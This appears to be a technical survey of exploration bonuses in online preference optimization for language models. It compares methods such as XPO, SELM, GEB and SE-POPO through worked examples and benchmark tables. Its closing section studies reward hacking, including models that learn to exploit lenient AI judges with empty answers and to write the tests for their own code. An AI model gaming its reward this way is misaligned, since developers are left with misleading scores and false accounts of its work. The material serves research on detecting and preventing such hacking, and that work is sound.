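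The delay is short at β = 0.05 because the KL penalty limits which responses are worth finding. If the model moves entirely to a response with a reward advantage of g, the gain exceeds the penalty only if the response's reference probability is above e^(−g/β). With an advantage of half a point at β = 0.1, every response worth adopting has a reference probability of at least about 1 in 150, so ordinary sampling will find it. With an advantage of two points at the same β, a response can be worth adopting even if the reference model writes it once in 485 million samples. Deliberate exploration therefore matters when possible gains in reward are large compared with β.

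Xie and colleagues stress that this problem remains even when all the data come from the current model, so it is distinct from the gap between online and offline training. It is also consistent with the fast convergence that Kim and colleagues describe, which begins only once a batch is large enough to contain useful comparisons. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes online preference optimization as reshaping a model's existing behavior more than broadening it, and as limited by what the model produces.

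### Exploratory preference optimization

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) repeats three steps:

1. For a new prompt x, sample one response y from the current model and one response ỹ from the reference model.
2. Have the labeler compare them, and add the verdict to the dataset.
3. Train a new model by minimizing the following loss over all comparisons so far:

L_XPO(π) = L_DPO(π) + α Σ log π(ỹ|x).

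The sum runs over all the reference model's responses collected so far, and α sets the strength of the optimism. The added term is the online VPO bonus with the reference model as π_cal, except that α here includes the factor β. Unlike online VPO, XPO compares each new response with one from the reference model. At the end, XPO keeps the best model from all rounds, which developers can identify with validation data.

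As with VPO, lowering the probability of the reference model's responses raises the model's implicit estimate of V, the best achievable penalized score on a prompt. The optimal policy π* satisfies

V = r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y))

for every response y, and a model in training implies an estimate of V by the same formula. If it gives an ordinary response only a hundredth of that response's reference probability, its implied V at β = 0.1 is 0.46 points above the response's reward.

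In the example with a and b, this term breaks the tie that kept online DPO from making progress. After one uninformative comparison of b with itself, the optimal policy and the reference model have the same DPO loss. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy gives b a probability of e^(−37.5), so its implied V is 0.5 + 0.01 × 37.5 = 0.875, the best achievable score. The reference model's implied V is 0.5, so any α above zero selects the optimal policy. In the next round, the current model writes a, the reference model writes b, and the labeler prefers a with 62 percent probability.

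Now suppose a is no better than b, so the reference model is optimal. XPO still tries a after the first round. From then on, each comparison adds 0.031 on average to the loss of the policy that prefers a, relative to the reference model's loss, while the bonus subtracts 37.5α. With α = 0.0001, the added loss is about eight times the bonus, and XPO returns to the reference model after enough comparisons. With α = 0.001, the bonus exceeds the added loss, so XPO keeps preferring a.

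The proof of XPO's guarantee rests on an exact formula for how far a policy π falls short of π*. Let e(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r*(y) be the error of the implicit reward. Then

J(r*, π*) − J(r*, π) = β E_ref[log π(y) − log π*(y)] + E[e(y) − e(ỹ)],

where the last average takes y from π and ỹ from the reference model. The first term is positive when π gives the reference model's responses too much probability, and the bonus pushes it down. The second term is the error in comparing π's responses with the reference model's, and XPO collects labels on exactly those comparisons. For the stuck learner in the example, the second term is zero and the first is 0.375, so a lack of optimism accounts for the whole loss.

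Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current model, as online VPO does, can prevent adequate exploration at small β, even if the reference model has good coverage. Their theory holds if the second response comes from any fixed source, or from a model chosen at random from all those trained so far.

Xie and colleagues derive these results by treating text generation as a sequence of decisions, one per token. The identity for V holds for whole responses because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text. Where the same action can lead to different states by chance, the identity fails for individual sequences, and they expect that the DPO loss would need changes.

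### Coverability

XPO's guarantee replaces coverage by the reference model with *coverability*, which measures how well the best possible dataset could cover the policies under consideration. For a class of policies Π, it is

C_cov = min over μ, max over π in Π and all x and y, of π(y|x)/μ(y|x),

where μ can be any distribution of responses. Setting μ to the reference model gives ordinary coverage. In the example at β = 0.01, ordinary coverage is about 268,000, because the optimal policy gives a almost always and the reference model gives it once in 268,000 times. A distribution that gives a and b half the time each has a ratio of at most 2, so C_cov is no more than 2. XPO never has to find this distribution, which appears only in the analysis and in the theoretical choice of α.

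The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and R, that Π contains the optimal policy, and that |β log(π/π_ref)| never exceeds a bound B. For a suitable α and with probability at least 1 − δ, the best model π̂ after T rounds satisfies

J(r*, π*) − J(r*, π̂) ≲ (B + R) e^(2R) √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T).

Ignoring other factors, reaching a loss of ε therefore takes on the order of C_cov/ε² rounds. Unlike online VPO's regret bound, this bound has no explicit factor of e^(1/β), so β can shrink as T grows. The guarantee then carries over to the true reward without the penalty.

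Coverability can still be very large for a flexible class of models. For a single prompt, it is the highest probability that any policy in Π gives each response, summed over all responses. If Π contains the optimal policy for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, and the reference model spreads its probability evenly over a very large number of responses, this sum is about e^(1/β), so C_cov reintroduces the exponential factor.

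XPO therefore has a real advantage only if the class is structured so that a label on one response gives information about many others. For rewards that are linear in d features, a more general version of the theorem replaces C_cov with a quantity that grows roughly in proportion to d.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the XPO loss in every round. For log-linear policies, the DPO loss is convex, so gradient descent can reach its minimum. The bonus is concave in the model's weights, and adding it can create local minima where training gets stuck. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to become harder as β approaches zero, which is where exploration matters most. The XPO loss is still differentiable, unlike many earlier objectives for optimistic exploration, so developers can train language models on it in the usual way.

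### Three rounds on a Llama 3 model

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, training it for three rounds at β = 0.1. A second model of the same size served as the labeler. The baseline was iterative DPO with the same setup. The table gives scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

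| Round | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, XPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.27 | 22.14 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 77.79 | 76.57 |
| 2 | 23.68 | 24.65 | 20.1 | 23.2 | 72.10 | 75.51 |
| 3 | 27.33 | 29.35 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 72.93 | 75.97 |

XPO's results are more consistent with a benefit from exploration than VPO's were. XPO has no lead in round 1, when both methods train on responses from the same starting model. It takes the lead in rounds 2 and 3, when it trains on responses from its own earlier models. But Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed for training can change win rates on the chat benchmarks by 3 to 4 points. XPO's final leads are 2.0 and 2.3 points, so a single run of each method can't show that the bonus caused them. Results on other tests were mixed, and XPO finished about two points behind DPO on TruthfulQA,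 which tests for common misconceptions.

The experiment also departs from the algorithm in the theorem. Both responses in each comparison came from the current model, which in theory can prevent exploration, and the bonus applied to the same responses. The bonus's weight, α, was 0.00001 in round 1, 0.000005 in round 2 and zero in round 3. At the start of round 1, DPO gives the log-probability of each response a weight of β/2 = 0.05, about 5,000 times the weight of the bonus, though DPO's weight shrinks as the model learns to rank the pairs. In round 3 the loss was simply DPO's, so any benefit from optimism in the final scores must have come from the first two rounds.

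Xie and colleagues also compared XPO with an earlier model that used the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, four times as many responses as XPO used. XPO scored lower on AlpacaEval (29.35 vs. 31.7) but higher on Arena-Hard (27.2 vs. 23.1). They present this as showing that XPO needs less data. But iterative DPO without a bonus also beat the earlier model on Arena-Hard, using as few responses as XPO, so the bonus can't fully explain why XPO needs less data.

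### Self-Exploring Language Models

Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM), by Zhang and colleagues, uses essentially the same loss as XPO, but replaces the reference model with the newly trained model after every round, while XPO keeps the original. SELM also collects data differently. For each prompt, the latest model writes one response, and the preference model PairRM ranks it against two responses from an existing dataset. SELM trains on the best and worst of the three. If the new response ranks second, it is discarded, so some training pairs contain no response from the model. Zhang and colleagues prove a regret bound for a version closer to XPO, using the proof technique of Xie and colleagues.

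Zhang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B (after an initial round of DPO) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds each. After each of the first two rounds, SELM and iterative DPO were within 0.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. After the third, SELM led by 24.25 to 22.19 on Zephyr and by 34.67 to 33.17 on Llama 3. They had tuned the settings that the two methods share for DPO and reused them for SELM, so the baseline is fair. Still, both leads are smaller than the 3 to 4 points that Xie and colleagues saw between random seeds in their setup.

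Zhang and colleagues also varied α, the strength of the bonus, on Zephyr. With α = 0.0001, SELM behaved much like iterative DPO, and with a large α it became too optimistic and less effective. As with VPO, developers have to find the useful range by trial and error.

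## Do exploration bonuses make models explore, and does it help?

The bonuses in VPO, XPO and SELM should bring the labeler good responses that ordinary sampling would miss. Once rewards have a common baseline, such a bonus doesn't cancel out of the training objective, contrary to what critics have argued. Two of their other objections hold in some cases. The bonus can waste an enormous number of comparisons on uninformative pairs, and it adds little when the KL penalty's weight, β, is large relative to the possible gains in reward. In experiments, language models trained with a bonus usually score slightly higher than models trained with online DPO on the same number of labels. Most of these gains are too small to distinguish from chance, and there is little direct evidence that the responses become more novel.

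### The constant that makes the bonus vanish

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that under the usual KL penalty, rewarding a high J*(r) has no effect. Fitting the reward with this bonus and without it leads to the same policies. For a single prompt, J*(r) = β log E_ref[exp(r(y)/β)]. They substitute DPO's implicit reward, r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and get

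β log E_ref[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = β log 1 = 0.

A bonus that is zero for every policy can't favor any of them.

The substitution drops the constant β log Z from the reward. DPO can ignore that constant, but J*(r) equals it. For each policy, the substitution therefore selects the one reward function with a J* of zero, which removes the entire bonus.

VPO's calibration selects a different one. Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses half the time, β = 1, and the first response's reward is higher by g. If the rewards must average zero over the reference model's responses, J* is log cosh(g/2), which is 0 at g = 0 and 0.43 at g = 2. The bonus then favors larger gaps, so it favors policies further from π_ref.

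For several other divergences, Li and colleagues show that the uncalibrated bonus pulls the model toward π_ref. With forward KL, the bonus becomes E_ref[log(π/π_ref)], which is highest when the two policies are equal. Maximizing it is ordinary supervised training on the reference model's responses, which offline VPO uses as its pessimistic term. In their experiments, the uncalibrated bonus lowered win rates in three of four tests with other divergences.

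This result also depends on the constant. If rewards average zero over the reference model's responses, π_ref has a penalized score of zero, so J*(r) is never negative and is zero only if π_ref is already optimal. A calibrated bonus therefore favors moving away from π_ref under any of these divergences. Li and colleagues extend their claim to the chi-squared divergence, but it fails there even without calibration. The bonus is then proportional to the chi-squared divergence from π_ref, so the point they identify in their proof as the maximum is a minimum.

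Li and colleagues accept that the losses used to train VPO, XPO and SELM work. They note that SELM subtracts the average reward of the reference model's responses, which leaves the term −E_ref[log π(y)] after everything else cancels. That subtraction is calibration with π_cal = π_ref. They object that VPO requires a distribution whose average reward is zero, which nobody has, so its experiments use rejected responses instead. Rewards can always be shifted to average zero over a chosen π_cal, so the objection is valid only in that rejected responses are not a fixed π_cal.

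They also propose their own test of optimism: a bonus should favor a response more strongly the less often earlier models produced it. When π_ref stands in for the earlier models, XPO's bonus passes because its derivative with respect to π(y) is −π_ref(y)/π(y). VPO's bonus also passes if π_cal is the reference model, but it narrowly fails if π_cal is unrelated to π_ref, because its derivative then doesn't depend on π_ref.

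The general exploratory bonus (GEB) replaces the negative logarithm with other decreasing functions of a response's probability, π(y). Under a KL penalty, its three versions average −π(y), 1/π(y) or arctanh(1 − π(y)) over reference responses. XPO's −log π(y) belongs to the same family, so GEB is more a generalization of the earlier bonuses than a fix for them.

Li and colleagues trained a Mistral and a Llama 3 model for three rounds and repeated each run five times. With a KL penalty, Mistral's win rate against the starting model was 77.5 percent with DPO and 79.6 to 80.6 percent with GEB. Llama 3's was 72.9 percent with DPO and 73.9 to 74.6 percent with GEB. The standard deviations were about one point. GEB's average win rate was higher than DPO's in all 18 combinations of two models, three divergences and three versions of GEB, and the p-value was below 0.05 in 13 of them.

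These runs applied the bonus only to rejected responses. On Mistral with a KL penalty, applying it to all responses reduced the best version's win rate from 81.0 to 79.8 percent. Part of the gain may therefore come from pushing down rejected responses harder than DPO does, rather than from exploration.

### Comparing two bad responses

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, accept that the bonus is optimistic but show that the comparisons it produces can fail to test the optimistic assumptions. Their first example has one prompt and three responses, a good one with reward 1 and two bad ones with reward 0. The reference model produces each response with probability 1/3, π_cal produces the good one with probability greater than 1/2, and the learner knows only that rewards lie between 0 and r_max.

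With probability 4/9, VPO's first two samples are both bad responses. Comparing them says nothing about the good response, so the good response's estimated reward can be anything. VPO then selects rewards that make J* high. J* measures rewards relative to π_cal, which mostly gives the good response, so J* is highest when the good response has reward 0 and at least one bad response has reward r_max. The next policy therefore gives the good response with probability at most 1/(2 + e^(r_max/β)), which is about one in 22,000 when r_max = 1 and β = 0.1.

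The next comparison is almost certainly between bad responses again. It may change the estimated difference between them, but it can't show that both are worse than the good one. With probability at least 16 percent, this continues for ½ · e^(r_max/β) rounds, however strong the bonus is. At r_max = 1, that is 11,000 rounds for β = 0.1 and 243 million for β = 0.05. The proof guarantees a loss of at least 0.5 points per round, and at β = 0.1 the actual loss is about 0.93.

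So the exponential factor in VPO's regret bound reflects a real weakness in the algorithm. But the example requires a π_cal that favors the best response. VPO's online summarization experiment used rejected summaries for calibration, so it probably avoided this problem.

XPO avoids the trap by comparing each new response with one from the reference model, but this can create another. In Li and Yan's second example, the reference model almost always gives a response with a reward of 0. Two better responses have rewards of r_max and r_max − 2, and the reference model gives each with probability 1/κ. If r_max = 10 and κ = 10,000, the best response beats the common one in 99.995 percent of comparisons, and the second-best beats it in 99.97 percent.

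As long as both keep winning, the data can't show which is better, and the fitted model gives each about half the time. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, this lasts for the smaller of κ and ½ · e^(r_max) rounds, which is 10,000 rounds here. At β = 0.1 the model loses 0.93 points per round during this time, although the proof guarantees a loss of only 0.01. Comparing the two directly would quickly show which is better, because the better one wins 88 percent of such comparisons.

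XPO's theorem allows such a delay because its bound contains the factor e^(2R), where R is the reward range. At R = 10 this factor is 485 million, and the bound is not useful until well past 10^17 rounds. The delay in Li and Yan's example is also limited by the reward range and does not grow with 1/β.

To fix this, Li and Yan make the latest policy the new π_cal after every round, and compare one of its responses with one from the previous policy. In the second example, both policies would split their responses between the two good ones, so about half of the comparisons would be between those two responses. Li and Yan prove that regret then grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)) over T rounds. The exponent is 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1, compared with 0.5 for earlier methods, but the bound has no factor that is exponential in r_max/β. A badly matched reference model affects the bound only through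 κ^β, which is 2.5 in this example at β = 0.1.

The analysis covers a single prompt, and the bound grows at least with the square of the number of possible responses, so it can't apply directly to language. Li and Yan report no experiments. Wu and colleagues also compare responses from successive policies, but they add an explicit confidence width to the reward. They prove that regret grows only logarithmically with T for a broad class of divergences. Because the width takes a lot of computation, they also propose a sampling rule based on the derivative of the function f that defines the divergence.

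### When the KL penalty makes a bonus unnecessary

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* gives a reason to omit the exploration bonus. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty limits how far any optimal policy can move from the reference model, so samples from the reference model cover every policy that could be optimal. A learner that follows its current estimate therefore keeps collecting relevant data. The proof also covers cyclic preferences, which no reward function can represent.

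This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' example, in which online DPO can stall for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β. At β = 0.01, the stall can cause about 50,000 points of total regret. The logarithmic regret bound for greedy sampling allows far more, because it includes a factor of e^(1/β).

The paper's simulations used six responses, five reward features and β = 1. Optimism had only slightly lower regret than greedy sampling. At this β, no optimal policy makes any response more than 2.7 times as likely as it is under the reference model, so ordinary sampling already finds the responses that an optimal policy favors. The simulations therefore cover the easiest case for a method without a bonus.

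Developers often use a much smaller β. Li and Yan note that the best values for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02. At β = 0.02 the factor is about 5 × 10^21, so the guarantee for greedy sampling is useless in practice. A bonus may still be unnecessary, because a neural network can learn about rare responses from labels on similar, more common ones.

### Optimism about win rates

The factors exponential in R arise because near-unanimous verdicts contain little information about the size of a reward gap. When one response has a reward 10 points higher than the other, an error in the estimated win probability can correspond to a reward error about 22,000 times as large.

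*Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SE-POPO, a method that avoids this conversion. Its bonus is the predicted probability that the model's response beats one from a separate *sampler* policy. After a number of rounds, the trained policy becomes the new sampler and the process repeats. Even a poor sampler leads to a policy that beats it by a constant amount of reward, so after about R repetitions the sampler's responses are nearly as good as the best ones, which makes the comparisons informative.

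The number of labels required grows as R⁷/ε², where ε is the permitted loss, with no exponential factor in R or 1/β. The theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features and that β shrinks as the number of rounds grows. It settles whether any practical online method could avoid exponential growth in R, which Xie and colleagues had left open.

The full bonus requires new samples at every training step, which was too slow for Chen and colleagues' experiments. The version they trained with keeps only the average of σ(−β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))) over the sampler's responses y′. Like XPO's bonus, this term lowers the probability of familiar responses. But it cannot exceed 1, so the incentive to lower a response's probability shrinks as the response becomes rare. XPO's logarithm has no such limit and keeps rewarding further reductions.

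Chen and colleagues also tested which responses to compare in iterative DPO without a bonus. The two choices gave nearly equal results after two rounds. After three, the win rate against the starting model was 91.2 percent when both responses came from the current model and 89.4 percent when one came from the reference model. Li and Yan's second example predicts this pattern, in which comparisons with the reference model become less useful as the trained model improves. The pattern also helps explain why XPO's experiments could succeed with both responses from the current model, although its theorem requires one from elsewhere.

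### Counts and confidence widths

The bonuses so far contain no estimate of how uncertain a particular response's reward is. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) returns to the older approach of counting. Its method, COPO, adds the average of 1/√(N(x, y) + λ) over the current model's responses to the DPO objective, where N(x, y) is the number of times response y to prompt x has appeared and λ is a small constant. If every response has its own separate reward, this fraction is the confidence width of the linear case.

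Long responses almost never repeat, so COPO estimates the counts with random coin flips. Each time a response appears in the data, it receives a random list of +1s and −1s, and a small network learns to predict the list from the language model's internal representation of the response. If a response has appeared N times, the best prediction is the average of its N lists, and the squared entries of that average equal 1/N on average. The average squared entry of the network's output therefore estimates 1/N, including for new responses with similar representations.

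*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidence width as its exploration bonus. Its method, DEPO, represents each comparison by the difference between the two responses' internal representations, compressed to 512 numbers. The width is larger when a comparison is unlike earlier ones, and DEPO adds it to the predicted reward gap before calculating the win probability. If the comparisons cover the representation space well, the regret bound is tighter than in the worst case, but it still grows exponentially with the scale of the reward.

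DEPO's practical loss is harder to interpret as exploration. It computes the width only for comparisons already in the dataset, where the width is a fixed number that changes each comparison's weight. At the start of training, a larger width reduces that weight. As printed in the paper, the loss also rewards raising the probability of the sampler's responses, while SE-POPO's bonus rewards lowering it.

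### Are the gains larger than chance?

The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores after three rounds of training. Each row compares a bonus with the online DPO baseline in the same paper.

| Bonus | Model | Online DPO | With bonus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | Zephyr-7B | 22.19 | 22.15 | −0.04 |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B | 22.19 | 24.25 | +2.06 |
| COPO | Zephyr-7B | 22.19 | 26.91 | +4.72 |
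| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.17 | 34.67 | +1.50 |
| COPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.17 | 35.54 | +2.37 |
| XPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 27.33 | 29.35 | +2.02 |
| GEB, three versions | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 25.72 | 24.90 to 28.27 | −0.82 to +2.55 |
| SE-POPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 36.10 | 40.12 | +4.02 |
| DEPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 36.14 | 41.56 | +5.42 |

Only COPO on Zephyr, SE-POPO and DEPO gained more than the 3 to 4 points that Xie and colleagues saw between random seeds.

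COPO's gain on Zephyr doesn't seem to come from exploration. Its lead over DPO was 5.9 points after the first round, 5.1 after the second and 4.7 after the third. As with VPO, a lead in the first round can't come from better data. The DPO and SELM scores are also identical to those in the SELM paper, so differences in software or the judge may have contributed to the gap.

SE-POPO's results are more consistent with exploration. On held-out prompts from the training distribution, its win rate led DPO's by 0.1 points after one round, 1.7 after two and 1.0 after three. The lead appears after the first round, when exploration should start to help, but it is small, and Chen and colleagues report only one figure per method and round. DEPO's final win rate on the same test was 74.1 percent, compared with 72.5 for DPO and 73.2 for SE-POPO. However, the DEPO paper's baselines appear to be the same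 runs that Chen and colleagues reported, so it is not an independent replication. On the two tests that use the training preference model, all the baseline win rates and average rewards from the first two rounds match Chen and colleagues' figures after rounding.

Older bonuses do worse when other researchers use them as baselines. Li and colleagues' main comparison used SELM, XPO and VPO to train both models under a KL penalty. The six resulting win rates ranged from 1.5 points below DPO's to 1.3 points above, and were 0.1 points below on average. The strongest evidence for a real effect comes from the repeated runs of GEB, where the gain was one to three points.

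Chen and colleagues' scores also allow a rough estimate of how many labels a bonus saves. DPO's win rate was 66.6 percent after two rounds and 72.4 percent after three, while SE-POPO's was 68.2 percent after two. By linear interpolation, DPO would need about 2.3 rounds to reach 68.2 percent, so SE-POPO saved roughly an eighth of the labels. In theory, the savings are exponential in the worst case, but these chat tasks seem to be far from that case.

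### Do the responses become more novel?

A higher score doesn't show that a model explored, since a bonus also changes how the model learns from the data it already has. Several of these papers measured novelty more directly. Li and colleagues found that models trained with GEB wrote more responses with a low probability under π_ref. But any movement away from the reference model has this effect, and longer responses have lower probabilities even when their content is ordinary. Li and colleagues also measured the share of word sequences in the responses that were distinct. For two-word sequences, it was 27.0 percent for DPO and 26.9 to 27.4 percent for GEB, which is practically no difference.

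Bai and colleagues tracked their estimate of 1/√N for newly collected responses. A strong bonus led to more novel responses in the first two rounds and fewer in the third, while a weak bonus increased novelty gradually. A medium bonus gave the best final score. This shows that training can raise the quantity COPO rewards. Checking whether the responses differ in ways that matter to a reader would require a separate measure, and Bai and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent novelty may come from longer responses.

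Zhang and colleagues measured how widely each method's comparisons spread over the representation space. They report an effective dimension of 81 percent of the maximum for DEPO and 73 percent for DPO, with XPO and SE-POPO in between. They also report that ten directions account for 69 percent of the variation in DPO's comparisons, but by their own formulas this is incompatible with the 73 percent figure. With that much variation in ten directions, the effective dimension can't exceed 21, about 4 percent of the maximum of 512. The reported ranking may still be right, but the measurement is weak evidence until someone corrects it.

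Problems with a known best answer provide clearer evidence. Li and colleagues simulated a bandit with 1,000 options, in which the best option started with a very low probability. After 5,000 rounds, DPO had settled on a worse option, while all three versions of GEB had found the best one.

They then tried to create a similar situation with mathematics problems. They removed every problem that their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved within two attempts, and trained on the remaining 12,000, using an automatic checker to label responses. Averaged over three test sets, models trained with DPO solved 56.9 percent of problems at least once in 16 attempts, and models trained with GEB solved 61.9 to 62.8 percent. This is a larger gain than on chat, as the theory predicts for tasks where good responses are rare. But correct answers may not have been very rare, because a model that solves a problem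 30 percent of the time still fails twice in a row about half the time.

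## Do exploration bonuses make reward hacking more likely?

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting faults in the reward rather than doing what was wanted. An exploration bonus leads a model to try responses with uncertain rewards, so it tends to expose these faults sooner. If the labeler recognizes a bad response as bad, the new label corrects the reward estimate and hacking becomes less likely, but if the labeler likes the response, the label reinforces the error and training amplifies it. No published study seems to have measured reward hacking with and without an optimism bonus, so the case for either effect rests on theory and on experiments with other purposes.

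### Too few labels or a mistaken labeler

*Estimation error* is the difference between the fitted reward r̂ and the labeler's own scores, caused by having too few labels. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) shows that, for a fixed list of options, the maximum-likelihood reward converges to the true one as comparisons accumulate, but can lead to overoptimization when data are limited. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single comparison involving a bad response can lead DPO and many similar methods to a very poor policy, even if the dataset covers the good responses well. With only one comparison, a response that the labeler would prefer 27 percent of the time has a 27 percent chance of appearing to be the better one.

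*Labeler error* is the difference between the labeler's scores and what the developers want. Collecting more labels from the same source repeats the error. *Judging the Judges* (2026), for example, tested five AI judges on responses that had been made longer without becoming better. Three favored the longer version, one favored the shorter, and one was nearly neutral. A model trained on verdicts from one of the first three will learn to pad its answers, however many verdicts it receives.

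*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes rewards that fail on unfamiliar responses from rewards that favor unintended behavior because of spurious correlations. Some errors fall between the two kinds. For example, if a reward model is too small to represent the labeler's preferences, more labels improve the approximation but never make it exact.

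The optimism bonus doesn't distinguish between these errors. Chen and colleagues describe it as leading the learner to overestimate highly uncertain rewards. But this uncertainty is about what the labeler will prefer, and it disappears once the labeler has answered consistently.

The classic measurements of overoptimization capture only the first kind of error. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained proxy reward models on labels from a "gold" reward model, then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that overoptimization was a persistent problem, though larger proxies and more data could reduce it. Systematic labeler error can't occur in this design because the gold model both supplies the labels and serves as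 the standard of truth.

The online language-model experiments with VPO, and those of Xie and colleagues with XPO, all used AI labelers, which make exploration cheap but can have systematic biases. The theorems for both methods measure success by the reward underlying the labeler's judgments, so they don't protect against those biases.

### A flaw that the labeler likes

Suppose the reference model has a 0.001 probability of giving a flawed response to a prompt, such as a confident answer that cites a nonexistent study. The response's true value is 0, but the labeler scores it 2. The labeler scores every other response at its true value of 1.

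The flawed response is missing from 200 samples of the reference model with probability 0.999^200 = 0.82. A learner that has never seen it and assumes it is ordinary stays with the reference model, whose average true value is 0.999. Once the learner knows the labeler's score for the flawed response, the policy with the highest penalized labeler score at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of that response by e^10, or about 22,000. The odds rise from 1:999 to about 22:1, so the policy gives the flawed response 96 percent of the time. The labeler's average score rises to 1.96, while the average true value falls to 0.04.

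More comparisons only make the learner more confident that the flawed response has a high score, because the labeler prefers it to an ordinary one with probability 0.73. On average, ten comparisons shift the odds by a factor of about 100 in favor of a score of 2 over a score of 0.

Suppose instead that the labeler scores the response at its true value of 0, while r̂ puts it at 2 because a few early labels favored it by chance. A learner that follows r̂ again gives the response 96 percent of the time. The labeler now prefers the ordinary response with probability 0.73, so ten comparisons shift the odds against the overestimate by a factor of about 100. The same exploration with the same number of labels therefore removes the error here, although it made the error permanent in the previous case.

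Suppose the reference model gives each of a hundred untested responses, one of them flawed, a probability of 0.001, and rewards can go up to 2. An optimistic fit can give all of them a reward of 2 without contradicting any label. The resulting policy produces each about 1 percent of the time, so the chance of missing the flawed one in 200 draws falls from 82 to 13 percent. If another of the hundred is excellent, the policy finds it just as fast. This learner is idealized, and XPO's actual bonus started with about 1/5,000 of the weight of the DPO term, so its effect on discovery was probably much smaller.

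Without a bonus, a learner may still find the flaw if it samples for long enough. Ten thousand draws from the reference model would miss it only 0.005 percent of the time, but would miss a one-in-a-million flaw 99 percent of the time. A bonus therefore matters most for flaws that are rare compared with the number of samples. Even after the learner finds the rarest of these, the KL penalty limits how often it exploits them, unless doing so raises the score by a large amount.

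A faulty reward is much less dangerous when it scores a bad response only slightly above a good one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses, which the starting model produces with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the faulty reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Maximizing this reward without a KL penalty selects the third response, which is the worst. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the third response gets only 4 percent, and average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.82 because the reward ranks the two common responses correctly. The third response overtakes the first only when β is below about 0.006. Labeler error on rare responses therefore does the most harm when β is small and the possible gains in score are large, which is also when exploration is most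 valuable.

### What training experiments show

To test this directly, researchers would need to train the same model with and without a bonus, on the same number of labels, and check both versions with a judge that doesn't share the labeler's errors. The VPO, XPO and SELM papers report benchmark scores, which can hide hacking if the benchmark's judge has biases similar to the labeler's. In the VPO experiment on Zephyr, the bonus didn't increase verbosity, a common form of hacking. After three rounds, VPO's responses averaged 1,713 characters and online DPO's averaged 1,717. This single length comparison doesn't show whether the bonus made rarer flaws more likely.

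The best indirect evidence concerns how often a model must produce a flaw before training amplifies it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on math problems, with an AI judge as the only source of reward. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) without a KL penalty. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

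Before training, Lyu and colleagues calculated each pattern's *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded examples per training step:

exposure = responses per step × rate at which the model produces the pattern × rate at which the judge accepts it.

Of the 36 runs in the main experiment, 12 ended in exploitation. In all 12, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, but in only 6 was it also the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The number of steps until exploitation was almost inversely proportional to exposure, so the model took about half as many steps to exploit a pattern with twice the exposure.

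Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses contained such a pattern, and it didn't learn to exploit any of them in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the model on examples to make the patterns more common. Exploited patterns had received between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began. The original model received fewer than 0.03 of these rewards per step, so at a constant rate it would need at least 7,800 steps to reach even 234. If a bonus made the patterns a hundred times as common, that minimum would fall to 78 steps. This is an extrapolation, because fine-tuning on known flaws is much more targeted than a bonus, which spreads probability over many unfamiliar responses.

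In some runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first. This could happen only while the model still occasionally produced the second pattern. In one run the model had stopped producing it, and the first pattern remained. This suggests that an exploration bonus could also make such replacements more common by keeping rare responses in the model's outputs.

How soon hacking becomes common in training depends on more than how often a model hacks at the start. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes, such as letting a model write the function that tests its own code. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled solutions hack. Sampling more solutions per problem could lead to an earlier onset, and Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because more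 sampling finds rare hacks sooner. But some models with a higher initial hacking rate took longer to reach the onset. The order of the training problems also had a large effect. On average, the onset came 97 percent later with four orderings that Deng and colleagues designed and selected using a simulator than with four standard orderings.

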